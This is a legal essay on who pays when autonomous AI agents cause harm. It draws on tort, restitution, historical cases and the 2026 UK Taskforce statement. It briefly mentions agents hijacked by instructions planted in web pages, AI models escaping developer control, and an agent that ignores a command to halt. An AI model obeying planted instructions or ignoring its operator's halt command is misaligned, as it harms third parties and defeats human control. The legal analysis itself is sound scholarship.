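# Who pays when autonomous software causes harm and no human directly acted: tort, agency and restitution

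## What a claimant must show before anyone pays

Autonomous software produces specific outputs or takes specific actions that nobody chose in advance or approved at the time. When it harms a stranger, no human may have ordered or even noticed the harmful step. The stranger cannot sue the software, because it is not a legal person, so a court must decide whether the stranger or a person or company behind the software bears the loss, and on what ground.

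Most of the law on who pays when autonomous software causes harm is much older than computers. It consists mainly of tort law, which covers civil wrongs, and the separate law of restitution, which makes people give back gains they have no right to keep. The 2026 lawsuits over OpenAI's agents have made the question a practical one, but a small commercial mishap shows the parts of the law more clearly.

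Suppose a trader in office equipment uses an AI agent, software that plans and acts over several steps, to buy stock and send it to customers. At a shared warehouse, the agent mixes up two lot numbers and instructs a carrier to collect forty printers belonging to another business, which has never dealt with the trader. The printers, worth £10,000, go to a buyer who has paid the trader £8,000 and has since resold them. Nobody at the trader's office chose the lot or read the instruction. The trader is the operator, because it uses the software for its own purposes, and the company that built the agent is the developer. The owner of the printers wants to recover their £10,000 value.

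### The parts of a tort claim

In outline, a claimant in tort must establish a defendant who is a legal person, conduct by that defendant, fault (unless a rule of strict liability makes it unnecessary), a causal link, and a loss of a kind the law compensates. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not. Negligence is the tort of failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In England, its elements are a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and foreseeable loss. A Lawfare explainer lists the American elements as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury, with variations from state to state. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to largely govern frontier AI in the United States until regulation grows stronger.

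Loss is the easy part of the printer case. The goods are gone, whoever or whatever misdirected them.

Conduct is harder to show. The trader switched the agent on and gave it authority to instruct carriers, but the trader's staff did not send the printers. The owner can argue that the sending itself counts as the trader's act. This requires attribution, the legal step that makes an event caused by software count against a particular person or company. Alternatively, the owner can complain of an earlier human decision, such as letting the agent run without a check on lot numbers. The choice matters because the owner can usually recover for an earlier decision only if it was careless, and it may not have been.

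The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, uses an example to separate fault from foreseeability. A household robot, designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them, passes an enormous number of tests without harming anyone. In one home it then injures an infant while cleaning. It may have classified the child as rubbish, or it may have computed that the home would stay cleaner with the child out of the way, but nobody can tell which. The makers would like to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission doubts this would work, because "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected" and negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and a robot that shares a floor with an infant might hurt the infant somehow.

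Even if the injury was foreseeable, the family's claim fails on breach if the makers took all reasonable precautions, because they then broke no duty. The printers case is similar. Anyone who lets an agent instruct carriers can foresee a wrong shipment, so the argument would be about what the trader should have done to prevent one.

A claimant must prove both factual and legal causation. Factual causation usually requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The owner can easily show that the agent's instruction moved the printers, but a negligence claim requires showing that the trader's or developer's carelessness moved them, meaning that a further test or a human glance at the order would have caught the error. This is difficult if nobody can explain why the agent confused the lots, and the Law Commission adds that the claimant will probably need expensive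 experts and data that the developer guards as a trade secret. To contest legal causation, a defendant may argue that the software's unpredicted output was an intervening cause, so unconnected with the original conduct that holding the defendant responsible for what followed would be unjustifiable.

### Why the software cannot be the defendant

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, own property and answer a lawsuit. Legal systems confer it, and not only on human beings. Companies have it, and the Law Commission notes that a form of it extends to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. So software lacks legal personality because the law has not granted it any, not because it has no body or mind.

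*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) says that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. It finds that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled. When an object causes harm, the law normally holds a subject responsible, through rules such as those on manufactured goods or owned animals. Otherwise, the harm is treated as an act of God, a natural event that no reasonable foresight could have guarded against, and nobody is liable.

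Old suits against property, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), are only apparent exceptions. Alexander and colleagues explain that such suits give a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but do not make the property responsible for anything. They consider the rivers a similar case, because the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and not the water.

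A judgment against the agent would also be worthless in practice to the owner of the printers, because the agent owns nothing. Anyone who proposes making software a legal entity has to explain where its money would come from.

### How restitution differs

Unlike tort, which starts from the claimant's loss, restitution starts from what the defendant received. Its main ground is unjust enrichment, which does not require a wrong. English courts ask four questions about it. Did the defendant gain? Did the gain come at the claimant's expense? Is there a recognised reason why keeping it would be unjust, a mistaken payment being the textbook case? Does the defendant have a defence, such as having changed its position in good faith by spending money it would not otherwise have spent? The courts do not ask whether the defendant took care. The trader may have supervised its agent perfectly and still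 hold £8,000 from selling someone else's printers.

Restitution is measured by the gain, so the owner's claim starts at £8,000 rather than the £10,000 it lost. If the agent had sent the printers to be crushed, there might be no gain to return. Autonomy also complicates the claim, because a mistake ordinarily occurs in a human mind and no human had this transaction in mind.

Disgorgement is similar, but it is an order to give up the profits of a wrong, so the claimant must first prove the wrong.

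### The UK Legal Statement of July 2026

Few cases on harm caused by AI have reached the English courts. The fullest guide to how those courts might decide one is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports. Matthew Lavy KC led the drafting, with Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner.

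The Statement sets out the law as its drafters believe it to be and proposes no reforms. It does not bind any court, but it may carry weight because English courts cited and followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

It covers only harm that nobody intended. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on the expert group behind it, lists negligence, vicarious liability, professional liability, product liability and false statements among the subjects covered. He lists data protection, intellectual property, contract formation and use by public authorities among those left out. Restitution is on neither list.

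The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and they identify autonomy by three features: the relation between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. The printer agent has all three. The trader could not have predicted from its instructions which lot the agent would pick, cannot reconstruct why it picked that one, and controlled the goal but not the steps. The definition does not depend on how engineers built the system, so it should still apply when techniques change.

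Overall, the Taskforce concludes that existing English law can cope. Contract will settle most disputes between businesses in the supply chain, and negligence will be the main route for everyone else. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, similarly calls for targeted refinements rather than a new paradigm in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). But in its January 2026 draft, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), the Taskforce conceded that English private law "has never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" except in humans. Liability has historically rested on a person's own voluntary acts or those of a human acting for them.

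Lawyers have read the final text differently on how autonomy affects liability. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, takes it to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the text's acknowledgement that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both readings may be right. When no user intervenes, the developer is the nearest human decision-maker, but the system's independence also makes the particular harm harder to foresee and its cause harder to prove.

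### The routes from the software to a person who can pay

The owner of the printers has roughly these options:

- Treat the instruction to the carrier as the trader's own act. The owner could then sue for conversion, the tort of dealing with another's goods as if they were one's own, to which honest mistake is no defence. The fight would be over whether an instruction that no human composed is the trader's at all.
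- Hold the trader vicariously liable, meaning liable without personal fault for a wrong that someone else committed, as employers are for employees. The Taskforce rejects this for software, because the "someone else" has to be a legal person who is liable too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the final Statement accepts a neighbouring claim, for breach of a non-delegable duty: a hospital that must see that its patients receive careful treatment is likely to answer for harm its AI does them. A warehouse paid to look after the printers might be in a comparable position.
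- Sue the trader or the developer in negligence, for deploying, building or supervising the agent carelessly.
- Sue the producer for a defective product. In England this looks hopeless for the printers, since the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and in the Taskforce's view it generally does not reach software supplied on its own.
- Rely on a rule of strict liability for dangerous things or activities. Such rules grew up around hazards like bursting reservoirs, and a misrouted delivery is a poor fit.
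- Claim restitution of the £8,000 from the trader.

Under vicarious liability, if a clerk employed by the trader had misread the lot number, the owner could recover from the trader however carefully the trader had chosen and supervised the clerk. If software makes the same mistake, the owner has no such claim, although the trader's business and the owner's loss are the same. Much of the pressure to treat the software's act as the operator's own comes from this comparison.

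### The responsibility gap and the question of who pays

Philosophers have a related worry that is often confused with the legal one. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the machine while it performs as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that keep learning in use. In his example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so a meeting goes ahead without them and a considerable sum is lost. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer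 responsible, because it could not have predicted the lift's behaviour. On his account, society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is the weakest part of the argument as an account of law. Blame may well require control, but liability to pay often does not. An employer pays for the negligence of a driver it could not watch, and the court need not blame the employer to order this. The lift example also supports the argument less than it appears to, because the executive's loss was purely financial and negligence law seldom compensates strangers for that. The claim might fail even if a human attendant had stopped the lift. Matthias concedes in footnotes that the manufacturer might still be held responsible for selling such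 lifts without proper warnings, and that insurance and taxation can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Lawyers use "liability gap" narrowly, to mean a harm for which no natural or legal person is liable. The Law Commission observes that such harms exist without AI, and that the question in each case is whether the gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes of liability. Lavy told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI", and that in most real examples the decision to use it, or not to use it, causes the harm. But Lavy acknowledged that consultees had raised two gaps, one where deployment was reasonable but still led to harm, and one where causation cannot be proved. Lavy thought the problem more theoretical than real, and pointed to how inventively the courts had dealt with causation in mesothelioma claims, where asbestos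 victims could not prove which exposure had made them ill.

That helps more with proving causation than with proving fault. The mesothelioma claimants could not prove which careless defendant had harmed them, but someone hurt by a reasonably deployed system may have no careless defendant to sue. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, made a similar point in the consultation, asking for more attention to AI errors that cause harm "without obvious human fault". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published two months after the Statement, that gaps in law and regulation will leave some people without redress, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems.

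If the trader and the developer were both careful, the owner of the printers has no claim in negligence. The owner can then recover the £10,000 only if a court treats the agent's instruction as the trader's own. Otherwise, the owner can only pursue the £8,000.

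## Runaway horses, locomotives and spring guns before software

Long before software, English and American courts had to decide who pays when a candle, horse, locomotive or loaded gun causes harm while nobody is touching it. Their answers still bear on whether an instruction that no human wrote, like the one that sent the printers away, counts as the trader's own act.

### Trespass and the direct act

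In 1290 Walter de Brainton sued two guests, Herbert of Pinn and Herbert's son John, over a fire that had destroyed his manor. The Ames Foundation's *The Old Personal Actions*, a collection of early court records in translation, includes the jury's findings. A steward had stopped John from putting out a candle on a post in the barn, and the candle fell while Herbert and John slept. Nobody had set the fire by hand, so the two sides argued about care. Walter said the candle had been badly guarded, and the guests said the fire was an accident.

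Claims like Walter's used the writ of trespass, a royal order requiring a defendant to answer for a wrong, typically one committed "with force and arms". Lawyers soon treated those words as a formula. In 1317 a wine buyer complained that the seller had drawn off some of the wine and refilled the cask with salt water, and his pleading alleged the use of swords, bows and arrows. By the 1360s a claimant whose facts did not fit the formula could describe them in a special writ, which became the action on the case.

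Judges later distinguished trespass from case by directness. Trespass covered harm that followed immediately from the defendant's act, and case covered harm that the act caused indirectly. In the textbook example, someone throws a log into the road. A passer-by hit by the log can sue in trespass, but one who trips over it an hour later must sue on the case, the action from which modern negligence grew. The owner of the printers looks more like the person who trips, because the trader switched on an agent, the agent later picked a lot, and a carrier moved the goods. A court could call that harm direct only if it regarded the agent as the trader's tool.

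A few defendants had to pay without any act or carelessness of their own. In 1367 thieves broke into a guest's room at Walter Lassels's inn at Huntingdon while Lassels, by his own account, was away in Essex. By 1368 a royal court had awarded the guest £15, because innkeepers were liable for their guests' goods. But Chief Justice Knivet refused to imprison Lassels for the debt, because he was liable by law although he was not at fault.

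### Runaway horses and stray shots

*A Selection of Cases on the Law of Torts* (Ames and Smith, 1919) reprints *Weaver v Ward* (1616), where much of the later argument about accidents begins. Two London soldiers were skirmishing with loaded muskets as an exercise when Ward's shot wounded Weaver. Ward pleaded that it had happened by accident and against his will, but the judges did not think this was enough. A defendant in trespass had to show that the harm came "utterly without his fault", for example because another man seized the defendant's hand and struck the claimant with it, or because the claimant ran across the line of fire.

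In *Gibbons v Pepper* (1695) a horse bolted and ran the claimant down. The rider lost only because he admitted a battery (an unlawful use of force on someone's body) in his pleadings and tried to excuse it, when he should have denied it. The judges said that if the horse ran away against the rider's will, nobody could reasonably call the collision his battery. One report of the case adds that a bystander who whips the horse commits the battery, and that the rider commits it if his own spurring made the horse bolt, so the court would look for the person who had set the horse off.

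*Holmes v Mather* (1875) is harder, because the driver still had some control. A barking dog startled a pair of horses, and the groom driving them could not stop them but could partly steer. He got them round some corners but failed at another, and they knocked the claimant down. The jury found no negligence. The claimant argued that it was still trespass, since the groom had guided the horses to the spot. Baron Bramwell held that a direct injury gives a claim only if the act was wilful or negligent.

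*Stanley v Powell* (1890) extended this to an entirely voluntary act. Stanley was carrying cartridges for a shooting party, well out of the line of fire, when Powell fired at a pheasant and a pellet glanced off an oak bough and hit Stanley in the eye. The jury found no negligence but put the damages at £100 in case the law allowed them, and Mr Justice Denman gave judgment for Powell.

A rider on a bolting horse escapes liability for a personal injury because he did not act, while Powell escaped it because he acted without fault. These defences are easy to confuse, but the difference could be worth £10,000 to the printers. If the owner sues for conversion, a trader is liable even if it acted carefully, so it needs to argue that it did not act at all.

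The burden of proof also moved from the defendant to the claimant. Ward had to clear himself. In *Brown v Kendall* (1850), Kendall was beating two fighting dogs apart with a stick when he stepped backwards and hit Brown in the eye. Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts held that Brown had to prove Kendall had not taken due care. An English court held the same in *Fowler v Lanning* (1959), another shooting case. When nobody can explain what software did, this change may matter more than the fault rule itself. Under the older approach, an operator who could not say why its agent had confused two lots would have some difficulty clearing itself. Now the claimant has to prove the operator was careless, which is difficult without an explanation unless the court will infer carelessness from the accident itself.

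American judges also considered whether drivers should pay without fault, and mostly thought not. In *Brown v. Collins* (1873), in New Hampshire, a locomotive frightened the horses pulling a grain wagon, and they bolted and broke a stone lamp post. The owner of the post recovered nothing. Judge Doe accepted that an uncompensated loss was a hardship to its victim, but pointed out that forcing the other side to pay would often be a hardship too.

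Software rarely runs away in the sense these judges had in mind. A bolting horse has visibly stopped serving its driver, who is usually struggling to stop it. The trader's agent was carrying out its task when it picked the wrong lot, and would presumably have stopped if told to. The groom's excuse was that he had tried to keep control and failed, whereas the trader did not try, because it had bought the agent to avoid having to. An agent that ignored a command to halt would be more like a runaway horse.

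### The deodand

From the Middle Ages until 1846, English law in a sense held the object itself responsible for a death. When a moving thing killed someone, a coroner's jury could declare it a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The jury set a value on the cart, horse or millwheel, and the owner, even if blameless, forfeited the thing or paid the value to the Crown, or to whoever held the Crown's right to it. The dead person's family had no right to the money.

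By the nineteenth century juries usually set deodands at token sums, but around 1840 they began to set them at hundreds of pounds for locomotives. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting in Berkshire, killing several passengers in open wagons, and the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. Companies fought these awards, often on technical grounds. The juries' anger is understandable, since the common law gave a family no claim for a relative's death, however careless the railway had been.

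In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let families sue only if the death came from a "wrongful act, neglect or default". The money now went to the people who had suffered the loss, but they had to prove a wrong.

The owner always bore the cost of a deodand, so it is a weak precedent for making a machine itself pay. The deodand also worked only because a locomotive was expensive. Forfeiting one copy of an AI agent would cost its operator almost nothing, because the operator could start another the same afternoon. A jury would instead have to value the business that ran on the software, which would amount to fining the operator.

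### Railway sparks

Steam engines also started fires in the countryside. At first the courts treated these fires as ordinary negligence cases. In *Piggot v The Eastern Counties Railway Company* (1846), Chief Justice Tindal upheld a verdict against a company whose engine had thrown out burning coke, because there was no proof that the company had taken any precaution against this.

Courts disagreed about whether a railway company was liable for fires when it had taken every precaution. Sparks from the Taff Vale Railway burned a neighbouring wood, as they had several times before, and the company had paid for the earlier damage. The Court of Exchequer held it liable in 1858, but the Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision in *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860). Parliament had authorised the company to use locomotives, so it was not responsible for fires if it had adopted every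 means that science could suggest to prevent them and had run the engine without negligence. The court reasoned that locomotives could not run without emitting some sparks, so permission to use them had to cover the sparks that care could not prevent.

The Festiniog Railway in Wales also had a statute, but Mr Justice Lush found nothing in it that authorised locomotives. In *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868), the company was therefore liable for a fire started by sparks from its engine, even without proof of negligence. Mr Justice Blackburn applied the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, on dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and held the company "bound to keep the engines from doing injury". The Taff Vale's sparks were no different, so a landowner's right to compensation depended on whether Parliament had mentioned engines in the company's private Act.

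Road engines got less protection. According to PastPaperHero's *Powell v. Fall*, sparks from a traction engine on a highway burned Powell's hay in 1880, but Fall had complied with the legislation and nobody could show negligence. The Court of Appeal still held Fall liable. Bramwell, by then a Lord Justice, reasoned that someone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits will not cover the damage, the machine is a public mischief and should not be used. Five years earlier he had denied compensation to the pedestrian in *Holmes v Mather*. The two rulings are consistent if horses are an ordinary risk of the road and fire-throwing engines are not, but that distinction depends heavily on what people are used to.

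Railway companies kept their legal advantage for a long time. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* describes how railway interests in Parliament blocked attempts to replace the common law with a much stricter statute. The Railway Fires Act 1905 eventually made companies pay for burnt crops and farmland even where Parliament had authorised the engine, but only up to £100 a claim.

Of these rules, Bramwell's argument from benefit carries over to software most easily. The trader gets the savings from running its agent, and if those savings don't cover the damage the agent causes, it may not be worth running. Statutory permission carries over badly, because no English statute authorises traders to run purchasing agents in the way that railway Acts authorised locomotives, so an operator cannot rely on *Vaughan*. A legislature would also have trouble deciding what such permission covered. Parliament could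 weigh the fires against the railway because everyone knew that sparks from engines burned hay, but nobody can list in advance the side effects of an agent that selects its own means.

### Spring guns

Landowners used spring guns, which fire when someone disturbs a wire, against poachers and thieves. These guns are the clearest old example of a machine that injures a person in its owner's absence.

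English judges at first let the landowner off if the victim had known about the guns. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a trespasser who knew that there were spring guns in a wood trod on a wire and lost the case. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, discuss Mr Justice Holroyd's argument that a trespasser who knows about the gun fires it himself, so the shot is his act and not the landowner's. Whose act the shot was therefore depended on what the victim knew, which seems strange. Bohlen and Burns point out that nobody would apply this reasoning to a landowner who announced that he would shoot trespassers and then did so in person.

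The decision caused a public outcry, and in 1827 Parliament made it an offence to set such guns with intent to kill or seriously injure, except to protect a house at night. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the court allowed a claim over a shooting that happened before the Act. Thieves had taken flowers and roots worth £20 from Holbrook's walled garden. He ran wires to a spring gun among the tulip beds and put up no notice. The gun shot Bird, who had gone in after a stray fowl. Mr Justice Burrough said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

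The best-known American case has similar facts. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had repeatedly broken into over ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and lost much of one lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

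Writing for the Iowa Supreme Court in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Chief Justice Moore upheld the award because owners may not use a mechanical device to inflict harm that they could not lawfully inflict in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a bottle thief who threatened nobody, so they could not lawfully set a spring gun to shoot one. Justice Larson dissented, partly because the Brineys had said that they only meant to frighten intruders, and Larson thought the jury should have decided whether they intended to hurt anyone.

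The ruling depends on the Brineys having chosen in advance the weapon, its height and the kind of person it would hit, even though they did not know who would be shot or when. The trader's use of software differs because the trader chose an aim it could lawfully have pursued in person, buying and delivering stock, and never wanted anyone else's printers. *Katko* would matter if an operator set an agent to do something unlawful, or perhaps if the operator chose a goal that the agent could hardly reach by lawful means.

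Bohlen and Burns doubt that Burrough's maxim is a general principle, because courts allow barbed wire to scratch harmless trespassers whom the owner could not lawfully scratch by hand. They worry that devices cannot discriminate, and this may be the most useful part of this law for software. An owner who is present can tell a burglar from a visitor, give a warning and choose how much force to use, while a spring gun treats everyone alike, and "even a watch-dog" recognises only regular callers. Moore cites a case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

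American courts generally made the person who set a spring gun bear the risk that it would shoot the wrong person. As Bohlen and Burns describe the cases, the owner was liable unless the gun happened to hit someone the owner could lawfully have shot. Texas law allowed killing to prevent theft at night, but a Texan who guarded a melon patch with spring guns still took the risk that whoever touched the wire was not a thief.

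Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, compares *Katko* with security robots. A robot that mistakes a postman for a burglar is much like the gun in the melon patch, and a court could say that its operator took the same risk. But the Texan knew that the gun would shoot whoever came, whereas the operator of a robot that nearly always recognises postmen has some reason to rely on it. The better the robot is at telling people apart, the less its rare mistake looks like something the operator chose.

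### An autopilot over Ohio

On 18 July 1947, a US Army Black Widow fighter was flying on autopilot at 220 miles per hour over Wauseon, Ohio, when it hit a small Aeronca Cub. The collision killed Walter Hyde, the Cub's 23-year-old pilot, and Joanne Kyle, an 18-year-old passenger. The army pilot was on board and testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He had not seen the Cub and did not know he had hit it until he got back to base.

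In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) did not believe that anyone had kept a proper lookout. He held that those in charge of a plane "under robot control" must still keep a constant lookout, particularly on a recognised airway, and that a proper one would have prevented the collision. The government had to pay $6,500 for Hyde's death, $2,800 for the Cub and $10,582.50 for Kyle's death. Freed did not ask whether the autopilot had malfunctioned, and did not need to, because the crew was at fault for failing to watch where the plane was heading. The autopilot had presumably held its course, as autopilots of the time did.

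*Brouse* is the most direct of these precedents for semi-automatic machines, because under it an operator cannot use automation as an excuse for not paying attention. It helps less when watching would not reveal the error. The army pilot only had to see another aircraft, but someone watching the trader's agent would see a plausible lot number and would have to check it against the warehouse records to notice that the printers belonged to somebody else. If the agent sends hundreds of instructions an hour, keeping a constant lookout means redoing most of its work. In practice the trader makes one decision about supervision, when it lets the agent send instructions that nobody will check.

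## Escapes of dangerous things, strict liability and acts of God

The army had to pay for the collision over Ohio because its crew had not kept a proper lookout. Under strict liability, a claimant does not need to prove such a lapse. The best-known English rule of this kind comes from a case about a reservoir in Lancashire, and in 2026 lawyers started asking whether it covers AI models that escape their developers' control.

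### The reservoir and the mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks ran a mill near Ainsworth and wanted more water for it. According to legalguide.ie's *Dangerous Escapes*, they got Lord Wilton's permission to build a reservoir on his land and hired reputable engineers. The builders found five old mine shafts, loosely filled with soil and rubbish, and did not seal them properly. Nobody realised that the shafts led down to disused passages, or that Thomas Fletcher, who was mining coal nearby, had dug into the same passages from the other side. In December 1860 the water broke through the shafts under its own weight and flooded Fletcher's mine. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) recounts that water got in again in 1861, and that Fletcher closed the mine after a warning from the inspector of mines.

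Fletcher had much the same problem as someone harmed by a carefully deployed AI agent. The mill owners had taken no part in the building work and knew of no weakness in it. Their engineer and contractor had been careless, but people who hired independent contractors were not ordinarily liable for their mistakes. In 1865 the Court of Exchequer rejected Fletcher's claim. Baron Bramwell, who later made the owner of the traction engine pay for Powell's hay, dissented.

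The Exchequer Chamber unanimously reversed that decision in 1866. Mr Justice Blackburn held that a person who, for his own purposes, collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" takes the risk of its getting out. If it does, he is prima facie liable for all the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn presented this as existing law, and compared Fletcher to a person whose neighbour's cattle eat his corn or whose neighbour's privy leaks into his cellar. That person has done nothing wrong, and the neighbour brought in something he knew would be harmful if it got out.

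Two years later, in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the House of Lords also ruled against the mill owners. Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but distinguished the natural use of land from a "non-natural use", and illustrated the difference with two disputes between neighbouring mines. In one, the owner of the upper mine dug out all his coal and water drained by itself into the mine below, whose owner had no claim. In the other, the owner of the upper mine pumped up extra water, which ran down into the lower mine, and he had to pay although he had not been negligent. Cairns seems to have meant by "non-natural" little more than that the defendant had brought in something that was not there before. Lord Cranworth did not use the phrase. He thought it just that someone who damages another "in managing his own affairs", however innocently, should bear the loss.

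The judges had larger reservoirs than this one in mind. The Dale Dyke dam near Sheffield had burst in 1864, killing 238 people by the blog's count. A later House of Lords judgment, reproduced on judy.legal, records that Cairns, then a barrister, had advised on compensation after that disaster.

### The defences

Blackburn excused a defendant if the claimant had caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God had. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), Mrs Marsland had ornamental lakes on her land, made by damming a stream. In June 1872 the heaviest rain that witnesses could remember broke the dams, and the flood swept away four county bridges. The jury found that she had not been negligent and could not reasonably have anticipated such rain. The Court of Appeal held that she was not liable, because the storm had caused the escape.

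Judges have been much less generous to defendants since. In *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917), a Scottish town had diverted a stream to make a children's paddling pool. Extraordinary rain made the pool overflow, and the water ran down a street and damaged railway property. The House of Lords held the town liable. Lord Finlay reasoned that anyone who replaces a natural channel must make the new one big enough for even extraordinary rain, and he doubted the jury's findings in Mrs Marsland's case. Heavy rain is a normal hazard in the west of Scotland, and by this standard a flood is an excuse only if it is almost unimaginable.

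A defendant may also blame a stranger. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a basin on an upper floor of a Melbourne building and turned the tap full on, and the overflow spoiled Lothian's stock on a lower floor. The jury found the act malicious, and the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that the building's occupier did not have to pay. But the defence fails if the defendant should have guarded against the interference. In *Northwestern Utilities v London Guarantee* (1936), sewer works by the city of Edmonton disturbed a gas main, and the leak burned down a hotel. The gas company had to pay because it should have monitored the works.

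A hacker who took over the trader's agent might be a stranger in this sense. But if the hacker did it by planting instructions in a web page, a well-known way to misdirect agents, the trader would look more like the gas company. The agent itself cannot be the stranger, because it is not a person and the trader put it to work.

Consent is another defence, and courts infer it fairly readily when the dangerous thing also benefits the claimant. In *Carstairs v Taylor* (1871), a rat gnawed through a box that collected rainwater from a warehouse roof, and the water damaged a ground-floor tenant's goods. Bramwell rejected the tenant's claim because the gutters served landlord and tenant alike. A business that joins an online market knowing that AI agents do the trading might lose on similar grounds. The owner of the forty printers would not, at least if it did not know that other customers of the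 warehouse used agents.

Statutory authority can be a defence, as it was for the Taff Vale Railway's sparks, but much depends on whether the statute requires the activity or only permits it. In *Green v Chelsea Waterworks* (1894), a water main burst, and the company was not liable without negligence because Parliament required it to keep its mains under pressure. In *Charing Cross Electricity Supply v Hydraulic Power* (1914), burst mains damaged electric cables under London streets. The company was permitted but not required to run its mains, and its Act preserved liability for nuisance, so it had to pay.

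### How the rule shrank

American judges were sceptical of *Rylands* early on. New Hampshire rejected it in 1873, in the case of the stone lamp post, and New York did the same that year in *Losee v Buchanan*. A paper mill's steam boiler had exploded and flown through Losee's buildings in Schuylerville, New York. Commissioner Earl held that the boiler's users were liable only if they had been negligent. Society, Earl wrote, must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads, and each person gives up some protection in return for a share of the benefit. Losee also sued the boiler's makers, and the same court held that they owed him no duty because he had not bought it from them. If courts took the same view of software, a stranger harmed by an AI agent could have to prove negligence against its operator and have no claim against its developer.

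English courts kept the rule and narrowed it. *Rickards* redefined non-natural use as a special use that brings increased danger to others, which excluded ordinary plumbing. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector working there. She lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. Under this requirement, someone injured outside the factory could have had a stronger claim than someone injured inside it.

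*Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) added a requirement that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, though not necessarily how the thing would escape. For years, workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent, which soaked through the floor and travelled underground to a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. The company had to find a new supply, at a cost of about £1 million. The House of Lords thought that storing chemicals in quantity was plainly a non-natural use of land, but the tannery won because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen this kind of damage.

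In the same year the High Court of Australia abolished the rule as a separate ground of liability, with the majority in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* holding that negligence had absorbed it. A contractor's welding sparks had set fire to insulation material in a cold store, and the fire ruined a company's frozen vegetables. The port authority still had to pay, because a person who brings a serious danger onto land has a non-delegable duty to see that others take care with it. Fletcher would probably have won on this basis too, since his neighbours' contractors had been careless. A claimant harmed by software would have more trouble, because it is not obvious what carelessness by an AI agent would mean.

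The House of Lords declined to follow Australia in *Transco v Stockport* (2003). A leaking pipe that supplied a council's block of flats had washed away an embankment and left a gas main unsupported, and Transco spent about £94,000 on the repair. The judges kept the rule but treated it as a branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects the use of land, so it does not cover personal injury. Lord Bingham confined it to things that create an exceptionally high risk and to uses that are extraordinary for their time and place, and a domestic water supply met neither condition. Lord Hoffmann thought it relevant that property owners can usually insure against such damage, and observed that counsel could not find a successful claim under the rule since the Second World War.

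### The American test

Most American states later accepted strict liability for a short list of activities, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. The usual modern statement is section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements to summarise the law, and courts may adopt them or not. Under section 20, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for physical harm that results from it. An activity is abnormally dangerous if:

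1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common usage.

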